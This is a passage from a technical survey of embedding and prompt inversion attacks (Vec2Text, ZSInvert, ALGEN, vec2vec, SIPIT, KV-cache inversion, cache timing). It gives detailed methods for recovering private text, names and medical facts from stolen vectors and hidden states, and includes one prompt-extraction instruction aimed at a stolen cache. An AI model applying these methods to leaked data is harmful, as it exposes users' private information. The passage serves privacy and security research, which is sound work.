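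The figures are neither an upper limit nor a typical rate. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, followed a single guess, and made two passes over their training data, compared with 100 by Morris and colleagues. This may be why they recovered at most 14.8% of texts from GTR, while the 2023 attack reached 92% on the same encoder, although the texts were also different. They trained once for each encoder and give no confidence intervals, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The ranking of the encoders might also change under another attack.

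### ZSInvert: search without a trained inverter

Vec2Text needs new models for every encoder. ZSInvert, by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, replaces them with a search that works on any encoder the attacker can query. It has three stages:

1. A general-purpose language model starts writing from the prompt "tell me a story", and the encoder's scores guide it token by token, as described earlier. The search keeps the best 30 texts at each step and tries 30 next tokens for each.
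2. The search runs again with a prompt asking for a sentence similar to the best text so far.
3. A correction model reads the results of the second stage and predicts the original text. Its prediction becomes the starting point for another round of the second stage.

The language model keeps the search among plausible sentences, and the cosine similarity guides it towards the right one. The correction model needs training only once, because it doesn't take vectors as input. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained it for ten minutes on reconstructions from one encoder, Contriever, and it also improved the results on three others.

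On web passages of 32 tokens, ZSInvert reached an F1 between 50 and 60 on all four encoders. It seldom reproduces the original wording. From one vector, for example, it recovered that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450, but phrased it differently. All four encoders have public weights, so the experiments do not show how well the method works through a commercial API.

ZSInvert took about 90 seconds and nine rounds of its second and third stages to invert one vector. Whether it needs fewer queries than Vec2Text depends on how many vectors the attacker holds, though Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe it as needing many fewer. With 30 texts kept and 30 proposals for each, it makes up to 900 encoder queries per token, or about 29,000 per round for a 32-token text and 260,000 over nine rounds. Vec2Text needs about five million queries for training but only a few thousand per vector afterwards.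 With these settings, ZSInvert needs fewer queries if the attacker has fewer than about 20 vectors from one encoder, while Vec2Text needs far fewer for a whole stolen database.

ZSInvert also works better when the stored vectors contain random noise, which some operators might add as a defence. Other attacks reduce the number of queries by mapping the victim's vectors into the embedding space of an encoder that the attacker runs locally.

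### Length, subject and search budget

Longer texts are harder to recover exactly. In the 2023 tests on ada-002, the exact-match rate fell from 60.9% for 32-token passages to 8.0% for passages averaging 81 tokens. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. If each token had the same independent chance of being right regardless of passage length, the rate for the longer passages would have been about 28%. The much lower measured rate suggests that the attack also became less accurate on each token. Even so, F1 fell only from 96 to 84, so the attacker still recovered most of the words.

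ZSInvert recovers less of the wording to begin with, but it was less affected. On Contriever, its F1 stayed between 48 and 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens.

None of these experiments went beyond 128 tokens, although a typical chunk in a RAG database has between 100 and 1,000. Evidence from search suggests that a single vector loses detail when the text is long. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) compared one vector per long document with a method that encodes the document in chunks of 1,024 tokens and combines the evidence. On one encoder, chunking raised the average score on a long-document search benchmark from 63.4 to 81.9. This result suggests a conflict for operators, although the experiment did not test inversion. Shorter chunks can improve search but may also make the text behind each vector easier to reconstruct.

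A text's subject affects how well it can be reconstructed, because the inverter and corrector learn from a particular collection of texts. Morris and colleagues found that Vec2Text was generally better at words that were common in its training data, although it also recovered some that never appeared in it. In clinical notes, it did best on general words such as "arrived" and worst on specific medical descriptions. In their tests on other collections, the specialised texts were usually also longer, so the effects of subject and length are hard to separate. Elaasar and Lopes held the number of characters roughly constant and still found large differences between categories.

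A larger search budget especially helps with exact recovery. Morris and colleagues reached 77% of the final BLEU score after five rounds of correction, but adding beam search to fifty rounds multiplied the number of exact matches by two to four. Seputis and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 32 and 1 to 128 rounds, and found that increasing either improved the results. When time was limited, adding rounds usually helped more than widening the beam. Since an attacker can spend more time on the vectors that seem most valuable, an average measured with a small search budget may understate the risk to those texts.

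### High similarity scores and missing details

A reconstruction can score very high on similarity and still get important facts wrong. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though the birthplace and day of birth were both wrong. Names, dates and amounts take up few words, so changing one may barely move the vector. Li, Xu and Song report the same problem with GEIA. Given the embedding of a question about Fresno's population, it usually recovered a question about a city's population but missed the name "Fresno" in seven of ten attempts.

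Similarity scores are also well above zero even for text generated without the vector. As a baseline, Li, Xu and Song had GPT-2 write chat messages from only the first token and the earlier conversation. Measured by a separate encoder, these messages had an average similarity of 69 out of 100 to the real ones. GEIA scored 88 to 91, so a large part of its score reflects how alike chat messages are. Elaasar and Lopes report a similar measure, BERTScore, which was above 87 out of 100 for every category of prose and every encoder. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of that came from the vectors. They did not measure the recovery of names or numbers separately.

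A reconstruction can also reveal private facts without matching the original closely. Morris and colleagues tested GTR vectors of clinical notes, each cut to 32 tokens and containing at least one name. The real names had been removed from the notes, and other researchers had inserted fake ones. Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. The inverter without correction recovered 11% of the names, so the repeated queries again accounted for most of the recovery.

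Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tried to measure such leaks in emails from the energy company Enron. They gave GPT-4 each original and its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the email. The answer was yes for 82% to 92% of emails, depending on the encoder. One reconstruction mentioned St. Lucie, printing and a picture that was making money, all of which were in the original. But a reconstruction that revealed only the email's topic could also count as a leak. Reconstructions from the encoder with the highest leakage rate had an F1 of just 22.

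The attacker also cannot tell from a cosine similarity of 0.99 whether the remaining error is in a comma or someone's date of birth, and has no original text to check against.

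## Reconstructing text by aligning two embedding spaces

An attacker may hold stolen vectors but have no way to query the encoder that produced them. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a breach at a health chatbot or a job-recommendation site that exposes the stored vectors but not the encoder. The encoder may be private, or the attacker may not know which one the operator uses. Even an attacker with an account may be unable to send the millions of queries needed to train Vec2Text.

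The attacker can still run their own encoder and use as many of its vectors as they like to train a decoder, a model that turns vectors back into text. The decoder can't use the stolen vectors directly, because two encoders often give the same text unrelated coordinates. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that two open encoders, GTR and Granite, gave the same texts and found an average cosine similarity of −0.03. The attacker therefore needs a map from the victim's space to their own, and researchers call the search for this map alignment.

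Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that the attacker knows two texts along with their vectors from the victim's encoder. The victim's encoder maps the first text to (1, 0), and the attacker's own encoder maps it to (0, 1). For the second text, the two vectors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The only linear map that fits both pairs sends (x, y) to (−y, x), which is a quarter turn. The attacker applies this map to a stolen vector whose text they don't know, (0.6, 0.8), and gets (−0.8, 0.6). This vector is in the attacker's own space, so their decoder can turn it into text.

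Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no map between two real encoders is exact. The attacks below differ mainly in how they find the map.

### Maps from leaked texts and vectors

Huang and colleagues' attack, TEIA, assumes that some texts have leaked together with their vectors. The attacker uses these pairs to build a surrogate for the victim's encoder, which consists of a public encoder followed by a small linear adapter. Training adjusts the adapter towards three goals:

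- The surrogate's vector for each leaked text should be close to the victim's vector for that text.
- Any two leaked texts should be as similar in the surrogate's space as in the victim's.
- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell the surrogate's vectors from the victim's.

The attacker also runs a larger collection of public texts through the surrogate and trains a decoder on the resulting vectors. If the surrogate is a good copy, the decoder also works on the stolen vectors.

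Huang and colleagues compared TEIA with GEIA, giving each attack 8,000 leaked pairs. They scored the reconstructions with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On Wikipedia sentences encoded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, TEIA scored 22 and GEIA scored 14. On news articles, which had longer sentences, the scores were 13 and 6. TEIA did nearly as well when its surrogate used a different encoder from the victim's as when it used the same one, so the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the victim uses.

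TEIA did far better on the first sentences of clinical notes. With 4,000 leaked pairs, it recovered 99% of patients' ages, 99% of their sexes and 79% of their diseases, while GEIA recovered 8%, 95% and 19%. In one published example, TEIA's only error was replacing "history" with "past". This accuracy is surprising because TEIA scored 22 or less on other texts. Huang and colleagues enlarged the leaked set with altered copies of its texts. If some test notes closely resembled notes in that set, the scores would overstate what TEIA can recover from new notes.

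Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, replaced the surrogate with a single calculation. The attacker first trains a decoder for their own encoder, using 150,000 public texts. This takes about three hours on one GPU and doesn't involve the victim. The attacker then encodes the leaked texts and looks for the matrix W that brings the victim's vectors closest to their own. If vᵢ is the victim's vector for the i-th leaked text and aᵢ is the attacker's, W minimises

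Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

With the victim's vectors as the rows of a matrix V and the attacker's as the rows of A, the solution is

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

In the example above, V is the identity matrix, so W equals A. The same calculation also accounts for a secret rotation if an operator has used one to protect the stored vectors.

ALGEN needs texts paired with their vectors, because the attacker can't compute A without the texts. Raelijohn and colleagues list it as needing only leaked vectors, but Chen and colleagues define the leaked data as texts paired with their vectors. When Chen and colleagues write that the attack works "without training on leaked data", they mean that the decoder never trains on the leak. An attacker who can query the encoder can make the pairs themselves, with one query per pair.

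With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored a Rouge-L of 38 to 46 on six encoders, including 41 on both ada-002 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The decoder scored only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which need no alignment, so a better decoder might raise all of these scores. Vec2Text scored below 18 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same number of pairs. They also describe a single leaked pair as enough for a partly successful attack, but the score was only about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors.

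ALGEN recovered names and numbers less well. On OpenAI vectors, its F1 score was 34 for organisations and 14 for dates.

The leaked texts need to resemble the texts the attacker wants to recover. One reason is that 1,000 pairs are too few to determine a map for text-embedding-3-large's vectors of 3,072 numbers, so many maps fit the pairs perfectly. The usual solution, the pseudoinverse, gives the smallest of these maps, which discards any part of a stolen vector outside the span of the leaked vectors. If the attacker in the example knew only the first pair, this map would send (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6) instead of (−0.8, 0.6), and the cosine between the two results is only 0.6.

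In Chen and colleagues' own tests, ALGEN's scores depended heavily on the texts. On a collection of web-search passages, it scored 19 to 29 even when trained on data from the same collection, and 15 to 22 when trained on other web text.

### Zero2Text: learning the map during the attack

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, avoid this mismatch by fitting a new map for every stolen vector. Their attack needs no leaked pairs and no training, but the attacker must be able to query the victim's encoder. It builds the text one token at a time:

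1. A small language model proposes possible next tokens, and the attacker keeps a varied selection.
2. The attacker's own encoder computes a vector for each extended text, and the current map turns it into an estimate of the victim's vector.
3. Each text gets a score that combines the language model's score for the new token with the cosine between the estimate and the stolen vector. The cosine counts for more when the map's recent estimates have been accurate.
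4. The attacker sends only the highest-scoring texts to the victim's encoder. The true vectors that come back provide new pairs, and the attacker refits the map to all the pairs so far.
5. The attacker scores all the texts again with the new map, keeps the best ones and returns to step 1.

The attacker has no map at the first token, so they send a larger batch of texts to the encoder. They then send fewer queries with each token.

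The map runs from the attacker's space to the victim's, the opposite direction to ALGEN's. To fit it, Kim and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large entries in W. If the rows of E are the attacker's vectors for the texts sent so far and the rows of Ẽ are the victim's, then

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term λI gives the formula a single solution even when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. The texts also become more useful for this particular target as the search goes on, because the queries concentrate on texts that resemble it.

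Kim and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 web-search passages and 200 biomedical texts. They gave TEIA, ALGEN and Vec2Text 1,000 pairs from a different collection. The table shows Rouge-L scores for text-embedding-3-large.

| Attack | Web-search passages | Biomedical texts |
|---|---|---|
| TEIA | 6 | 5 |
| Vec2Text, with correction | 9 | 8 |
| ALGEN | 15 | 14 |
| Zero2Text | 26 | 25 |

The comparison favours Zero2Text in some ways. TEIA normally uses 8,000 pairs and Vec2Text five million, so the table shows how they perform with too little data. Zero2Text also made an average of 2,180 queries for each stolen vector. Recovering all 200 passages would take about 436,000 queries, while ALGEN needs its 1,000 pairs only once. Zero2Text still makes far fewer queries per vector than ZSInvert, which can make about 260,000 for one short text.

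Zero2Text's reconstructions are still loose paraphrases. It recovered the name and purpose of BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, from the vector of a passage about it, but missed the passage's reference to the heating and ventilation industry. When Kim and colleagues switched to a larger local encoder, the score on web-search passages rose from 26 to 29.

### vec2vec: no pairs and no queries

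Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, works when the attacker has only a large set of stolen vectors, their own encoder and a general idea of the texts, such as their language. It doesn't require leaked texts or access to the victim's encoder.

The method translates vectors through a shared latent space, an intermediate set of coordinates for both encoders. Each encoder has an input adapter, a small network that converts its vectors into a common format, and an output adapter that converts them back. Between the two is a network T that both encoders share. To translate a vector x from the victim's encoder (1) to the attacker's (2), vec2vec computes

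F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

where A₁ is the victim's input adapter and B₂ is the attacker's output adapter. A second function, F₂, translates in the other direction.

With no pairs, the attacker can't train the networks by comparing translations with the right answers. Jha and colleagues use four other conditions:

- **Adversarial loss:** discriminators try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the latent space.
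- **Reconstruction:** a vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own space should come out unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back should also return to where it started, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
- **Vector space preservation:** translation should keep the similarities between vectors the same.

The adversarial loss alone would not be enough, because a translator could make the translated vectors look right as a group while giving every text the vector of a different text. The other conditions rule out many such errors, but not all. For example, if the vectors were spread evenly around a circle, any rotation would satisfy all four conditions. The method can succeed only because real collections of vectors are uneven and different encoders produce similar unevenness. When Jha and colleagues removed the cycle-consistency loss, the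 preservation loss or the latent discriminators from one translator, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to about zero.

For the main experiments, they trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia text. They then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to the right vector in the target space than to any of 8,191 others.

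Between encoders from different model families, vec2vec found the right vector 82% to 100% of the time. Untranslated vectors almost never matched. Optimal transport, an older technique that pairs two sets of points by minimizing the total distance between them, also almost never found the right vector, even though Jha and colleagues gave it the target vectors of exactly the same texts. Among the three encoders built on BERT, however, untranslated vectors matched at least 99% of the time, so translation was hardly necessary.

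The average cosine between a translated vector and the correct one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but this is a poor measure of success. In translations from Granite to GTE, vec2vec averaged 0.87 and optimal transport 0.85, yet vec2vec matched 95% of the texts and optimal transport almost none.

### What vec2vec recovered from private texts

Jha and colleagues then used ZSInvert to try to recover information from the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. ZSInvert could now query the attacker's own encoder instead of the victim's. GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions leaked some information about up to 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of encoders. For 50 tweets, the highest figure was 67%. As in the earlier tests of ZSInvert, revealing only the topic could count as a leak, but some reconstructions revealed more. For example, an email to John about a list of trades was reconstructed as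 a sentence about future transactions that "may await John G".

They also tested whether vectors translated by vec2vec reveal diseases in medical records. They encoded 2,673 disease descriptions with the attacker's encoder and looked up the ten nearest to each translated record. When the encoders came from different families, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. In the best possible case, where the same model encoded both records and descriptions, the figure was 76% to 100%. Untranslated vectors gave 3% to 20%, and vec2vec beat them in 12 of the 14 translations between families. In all six translations between BERT-based encoders, vec2vec did worse than no translation.

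### mini-vec2vec: a linear map

Training one vec2vec translator usually took between one and seven days on a GPU, and it often failed. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different random starting points for each of two encoder pairs. Fourteen reached 80% accuracy for the pair of related encoders, but only three did for the unrelated pair. An attacker without any pairs of embeddings known to come from the same text could not measure this accuracy and would have to use the training losses or the decoded text to judge which translator had worked.

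Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found a much cheaper method that fits a linear map:

1. Centre each set of vectors on its average and scale all vectors to length one.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters of nearby vectors.
3. Match the clusters across the two spaces by comparing how similar they are to one another.
4. Describe every vector by its similarity to each matched cluster, and use these descriptions to find its 50 closest counterparts in the other space.
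5. Fit a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that moves each vector towards the average of its counterparts.
6. Apply the map, look for closer counterparts and refit, many times over.

Step 3 replaces the leaked pairs. Suppose one space has a cluster for football, one for tennis and one for tax law. The football and tennis clusters will be close together, and the tax cluster will be far from both. If the other space has three clusters in the same arrangement, the attacker can tell which one is tax law without reading any of the texts. With only three clusters, football and tennis are hard to tell apart, but 20 clusters have 190 pairwise similarities, which usually give each cluster a recognisable position. Dar repeats steps 2 and 3 thirty times and combines the results, because a single attempt often contains mistakes.

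Dar tested the method in all 20 directions between the five text encoders from Jha and colleagues' main experiments. It matched 96% to 100% of texts correctly, took less than ten minutes per pair on an ordinary processor, and gave almost identical results in three repetitions. The only difficult pair was GTR and GTE, for which the method sometimes settled on a worse map until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. The worse map still matched about 90% of texts. Dar measured only the matching and did not try to recover text from the translated vectors.

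### Do encoders share a universal geometry?

Jha and colleagues base vec2vec on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) summarises it as the idea that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input converge on the same statistical model of reality. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, that networks with the same objective and type of input, such as text, converge closely enough for an attacker to learn a translation between their embedding spaces without paired examples.

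Dar's results support a limited form of this claim. If a rotation can match nearly all texts between two encoders, their spaces must have much the same arrangement. But they are not rotated copies of each other, since the average cosine between a mapped vector and the right one was only 0.49 to 0.71 after the final step. Dar points out that centring the vectors lowers this figure because it removes a large component they all share.

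Different encoders seem to match more closely in which texts they place near each other than in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a study by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected similarity scores for the agreement that randomly paired inputs would produce. After the correction, measures of overall similarity showed little tendency to rise with model size, but agreement on nearest neighbours still rose. An attacker may be able to recover a text's topic from agreement on neighbours alone, but recovering its exact wording probably requires a more precise mapping between the two spaces.

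The evidence is weaker when one encoder handles images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that image and text models agree on broad categories but much less on the order of items within a category, and that their agreement on neighbours drops as the test set grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of this drop to the test itself. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so agreement depends on finer distinctions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) also found that image and text models agree substantially less than two models of the same type.

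In Jha and colleagues' experiments, vec2vec did much worse with CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and captions, even though all the inputs were text. It matched 0% to 72% of texts between CLIP and the five text encoders, and almost none when the text encoder was GTE or E5.

An attacker without pairs also needs many stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues trained translators from GTE to GTR with different numbers of GTE vectors, always with a million GTR vectors on the attacker's side. The translator matched 1% of texts with 10,000 GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with 500,000. mini-vec2vec used about 26,000 vectors on each side, but Dar does not report the smallest number that would work. For a database with only a few thousand records, an attacker would probably need leaked pairs or access to the encoder.

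It is less clear how similar the two collections of text must be. Translators trained on Natural Questions worked nearly as well on tweets for most pairs of encoders, but on medical records they matched only 1% to 60% of texts between different model families.

These tests are also easier than a real theft because they use training data that a thief might not have. Before translating any emails or medical records, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million Natural Questions vectors from the victim's encoder. An attacker who can't query that encoder would not have those vectors. Someone who stole a hospital's database would have only the vectors of its records, and would have to align them with vectors of whatever medical text they could find. Dar also drew both sides from a single collection. If the stolen texts and the attacker's texts covered different subjects, their vectors would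 form different clusters, and step 3 of mini-vec2vec could match the wrong ones. Neither paper tests this case.

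## Recovering prompts from hidden states and KV caches

Attacks that recover text from database vectors often lose names, dates and exact wording. Hidden states and KV caches reveal more because they contain separate vectors for every token. An attacker who obtains them can confirm each token before moving to the next, and can often recover a prompt word for word.

Most of the attacks below require the model's weights. The weights are public for open models, and a cloud provider that runs a private model already has them.

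### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model is almost certain to be injective in one respect: two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
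- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- Training starts from random weights with a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of prompt s in a model with weights θ. Then, with probability one,

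s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof takes two prompts and looks at the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set is like a thin curve on a sheet of paper, which a randomly chosen point has zero probability of hitting.

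One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the last tokens differ, the weights can switch off the rest of the network so that the state contains little besides the last token's embedding. If only earlier tokens differ, one attention head can copy information from the first position where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one. A gradient-descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into a set with zero volume, so training does not create collisions. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

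Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between states, so the states of two prompts could in principle differ only in the twentieth decimal place. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for near-collisions in six models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about five billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary in turn. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

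The theorem does not cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to fewer bits to save memory, because rounding can make two nearby values identical. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their tests when they rounded the weights to four bits. Rounding the states themselves is more likely to cause collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none with 8-bit states but a modest number with 4-bit states, mostly in deeper layers.

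*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes from the theorem that any system that caches, logs, quantises or transmits hidden states handles a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. That claim is too broad for heavily quantised states. The paper also includes embedding-based retrieval, but the theorem does not cover the many encoders that are not decoder-only models.

### SIPIT: one token at a time

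Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is "red", "green" and "blue", and each state is a single number instead of thousands. The private prompt is "green red", and its leaked states are 0.7 and 0.2.

1. The attacker runs the model on each word alone. "Red" gives 0.1, "green" gives 0.7 and "blue" gives 0.4, so the first word is "green".
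2. The attacker keeps "green" and tries each possible second word. "Green red" gives 0.2, "green green" gives 0.9 and "green blue" gives 0.5, so the second word is "red".

"Red" gives 0.1 on its own but 0.2 after "green", so the attacker must find the words in order. With a three-word vocabulary, the search takes at most six trials, even though there are nine possible two-word prompts. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, SIPIT needs at most T × V trials to search Vᵀ possible prompts.

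SIPIT usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. About a tenth of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the attack does not depend on predictable text. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The attack still works when the leaked states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

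SIPIT requires the weights and the state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave for future work an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state.

### Recovery by gradient descent

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) search for each token by starting with an arbitrary vector in place of its embedding and adjusting the vector until the model's output is close to the leaked state. They then test the real tokens nearest to that vector and keep the first one that reproduces the state.

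Słowikowski and Majewski tested the method on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small for ten-token pieces of web text. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but doubling the adjustments alone raised the rate to about 84%. SIPIT remains the better attack. On the same 100 prompts, it recovered every one at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

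Most errors were in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits, which attacks on database vectors often get wrong, were easier to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary language, but they did not test this.

An attacker can also check the recovered prompt without seeing the original, by running it through the model and comparing the resulting states with the leaked ones. If every token is correct, the states match almost perfectly. After a mistake, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. SIPIT makes a similar check as it runs, accepting a token only if the resulting state matches the leaked one.

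### Inverting a KV cache

Luo and colleagues attack the cached keys and values instead of the hidden states. They assume the attacker has the model's weights and can read a cache outside protected memory, as a cloud provider might.

Their first attack reverses the calculation that produced the cache. If x is the input to a layer's attention step for one token, the model computes the value vector v by multiplying x by a known matrix. The attacker multiplies by the inverse:

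v = xWᵀ, so x = v(Wᵀ)⁻¹

In the first layer, x comes directly from the token's embedding, so the attacker can look up the token. This also works for keys once the attacker undoes the rotation that encodes the token's position. In deeper layers, x mixes information from several tokens, and the attack recovered almost nothing.

The matrix has an inverse only if it is square and loses no information. The matrices in older models such as LLaMA-7B meet this condition, but most newer models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by storing fewer keys and values. Their matrices turn a long vector into a shorter one, so many inputs give the same output, just as many pairs of numbers have the same sum. The attack still recovered inputs nearly perfectly from the first layer of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the matrix's high rank relative to the size of the hidden state.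 That explanation seems incomplete, because the attack failed on LLaMA-3.1-8B, which shrinks its vectors by the same factor of four.

### Matching tokens against a KV cache

Their second attack, the collision attack described earlier, works on any layer and doesn't need an inverse. Like SIPIT, it looks for the token whose vectors match the leaked ones. It tests tokens in batches of 256, starting with those the model assigns the highest probability. It accepts a token whose distance from the leaked vector is more than three standard deviations below the batch average, then moves to the next position.

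This rule sometimes accepts a wrong token, which also spoils the comparisons for later positions. In one example, each wrong token had a 0.13% chance of passing, so the attack had about a 92% chance of choosing the right token if it was the 64th candidate tested. It would get ten such tokens in a row right only about 43% of the time. An attacker who can send known prompts and see their caches can measure typical distances and set a better threshold.

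Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The table gives Rouge-L scores out of 100. In the last two rows, the attacker used the weights of a related model instead of the victim's.

| Model | Inversion, first layer | Matching, first / middle / last layer | Matching with better threshold, first / middle / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 100 | 50 / 56 / 44 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
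| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99 | 71 / 62 / 68 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0 | 73 / 46 / 62 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 83 / 44 / 56 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19 | 84 / 36 / 58 | 100 / 98 / 100 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, using LLaMA-3.1-8B weights | 0 | 63 / 23 / 41 | 87 / 12 / 48 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B weights | 4 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 2 |

With the right weights and a better threshold, the attack recovered prompts almost completely from any one of the tested layers. Luo and colleagues also describe it as highly effective on fine-tuned models when the attacker has only the original weights. The first-layer score supports this claim, but the middle-layer score of 12 does not. The attack failed completely when it used the weights of a separately trained model.

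A third attack appends the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to a stolen cache and lets the model continue. It achieved an average Rouge-L of 42.

### Timing attacks and the size of the search

A customer who cannot read the cache may still learn about another user's prompt from how quickly a service replies, because many services share cached text between users to save work. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can send a guess at the prompt and watch for a faster reply, which suggests that the service had already processed the same text. Some services also give priority to requests that match cached text, which reveals the same thing.

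Luo and colleagues point out that common serving software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only whole blocks. A guess with 15 correct tokens therefore gets the same slow reply as one with none. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a block has 100,000¹⁶, or 10⁸⁰, possible contents. An attacker with direct access to the cache can compare each token's vectors separately, so they need at most 16 × 100,000, or 1.6 million, trials.

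The figure of 10⁸⁰ applies only if the attacker knows nothing about the block. If 15 of the tokens come from a known template and only one is private, 100,000 guesses are enough. Timing attacks are therefore a more realistic threat to short secrets in predictable text than to whole prompts.

An operator can stop these attacks by not sharing caches between users, but this can slow replies. Wu and colleagues found that the first token could take up to 14 times as long to appear for a 10,000-token prompt on Mistral-7B. Their system, CachePrune, shares only the parts of a prompt that a privacy detector classifies as harmless. In prompts built from a web-search collection, the detector marked only 0.2% of tokens as sensitive. CachePrune produced the first token up to 4.5 times faster than a system without sharing. Any sensitive text that the detector misses remains exposed, and an attacker may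 be able to guess hidden words from the shared text around them. When Wu and colleagues tested such guessing, the attacker recovered 2.2% of the sensitive items exactly.

### Models split between machines

Some systems divide a large model between several participants' computers. Each computer runs a few layers and sends the hidden states to the next, so every participant after the first receives a representation of the user's prompt. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a participant who does the assigned work correctly but also keeps the hidden states and tries to recover the prompt from them.

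The attacker first searches for input vectors that would produce the received states, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to real token embeddings. Then, at each position in order, the attacker tests the ten tokens nearest to the vector found there, plus ten that a small language model predicts from the text so far, and keeps the token whose state best matches the received one. The predictions help with words such as "of", which are hard to identify from the vector alone.

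Qu and colleagues tested the attack on 150 airline reviews, with Llama-65B split among four participants, the last of whom was the attacker. Working back through 60 layers, the attacker recovered 88.4% of tokens, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. The attack recovered only 66% of names and other key terms in full, partly because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. Recovery fell only slightly with more layers. When the model was split five ways, the attack recovered 93.2% of tokens after 16 layers and 87.5% after 64.

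The attack also works when the attacker lacks some of the weights. Users often adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Each participant receives only the extra weights for its own layers. Qu and colleagues estimated the missing weights during the attack and recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a model adapted this way.

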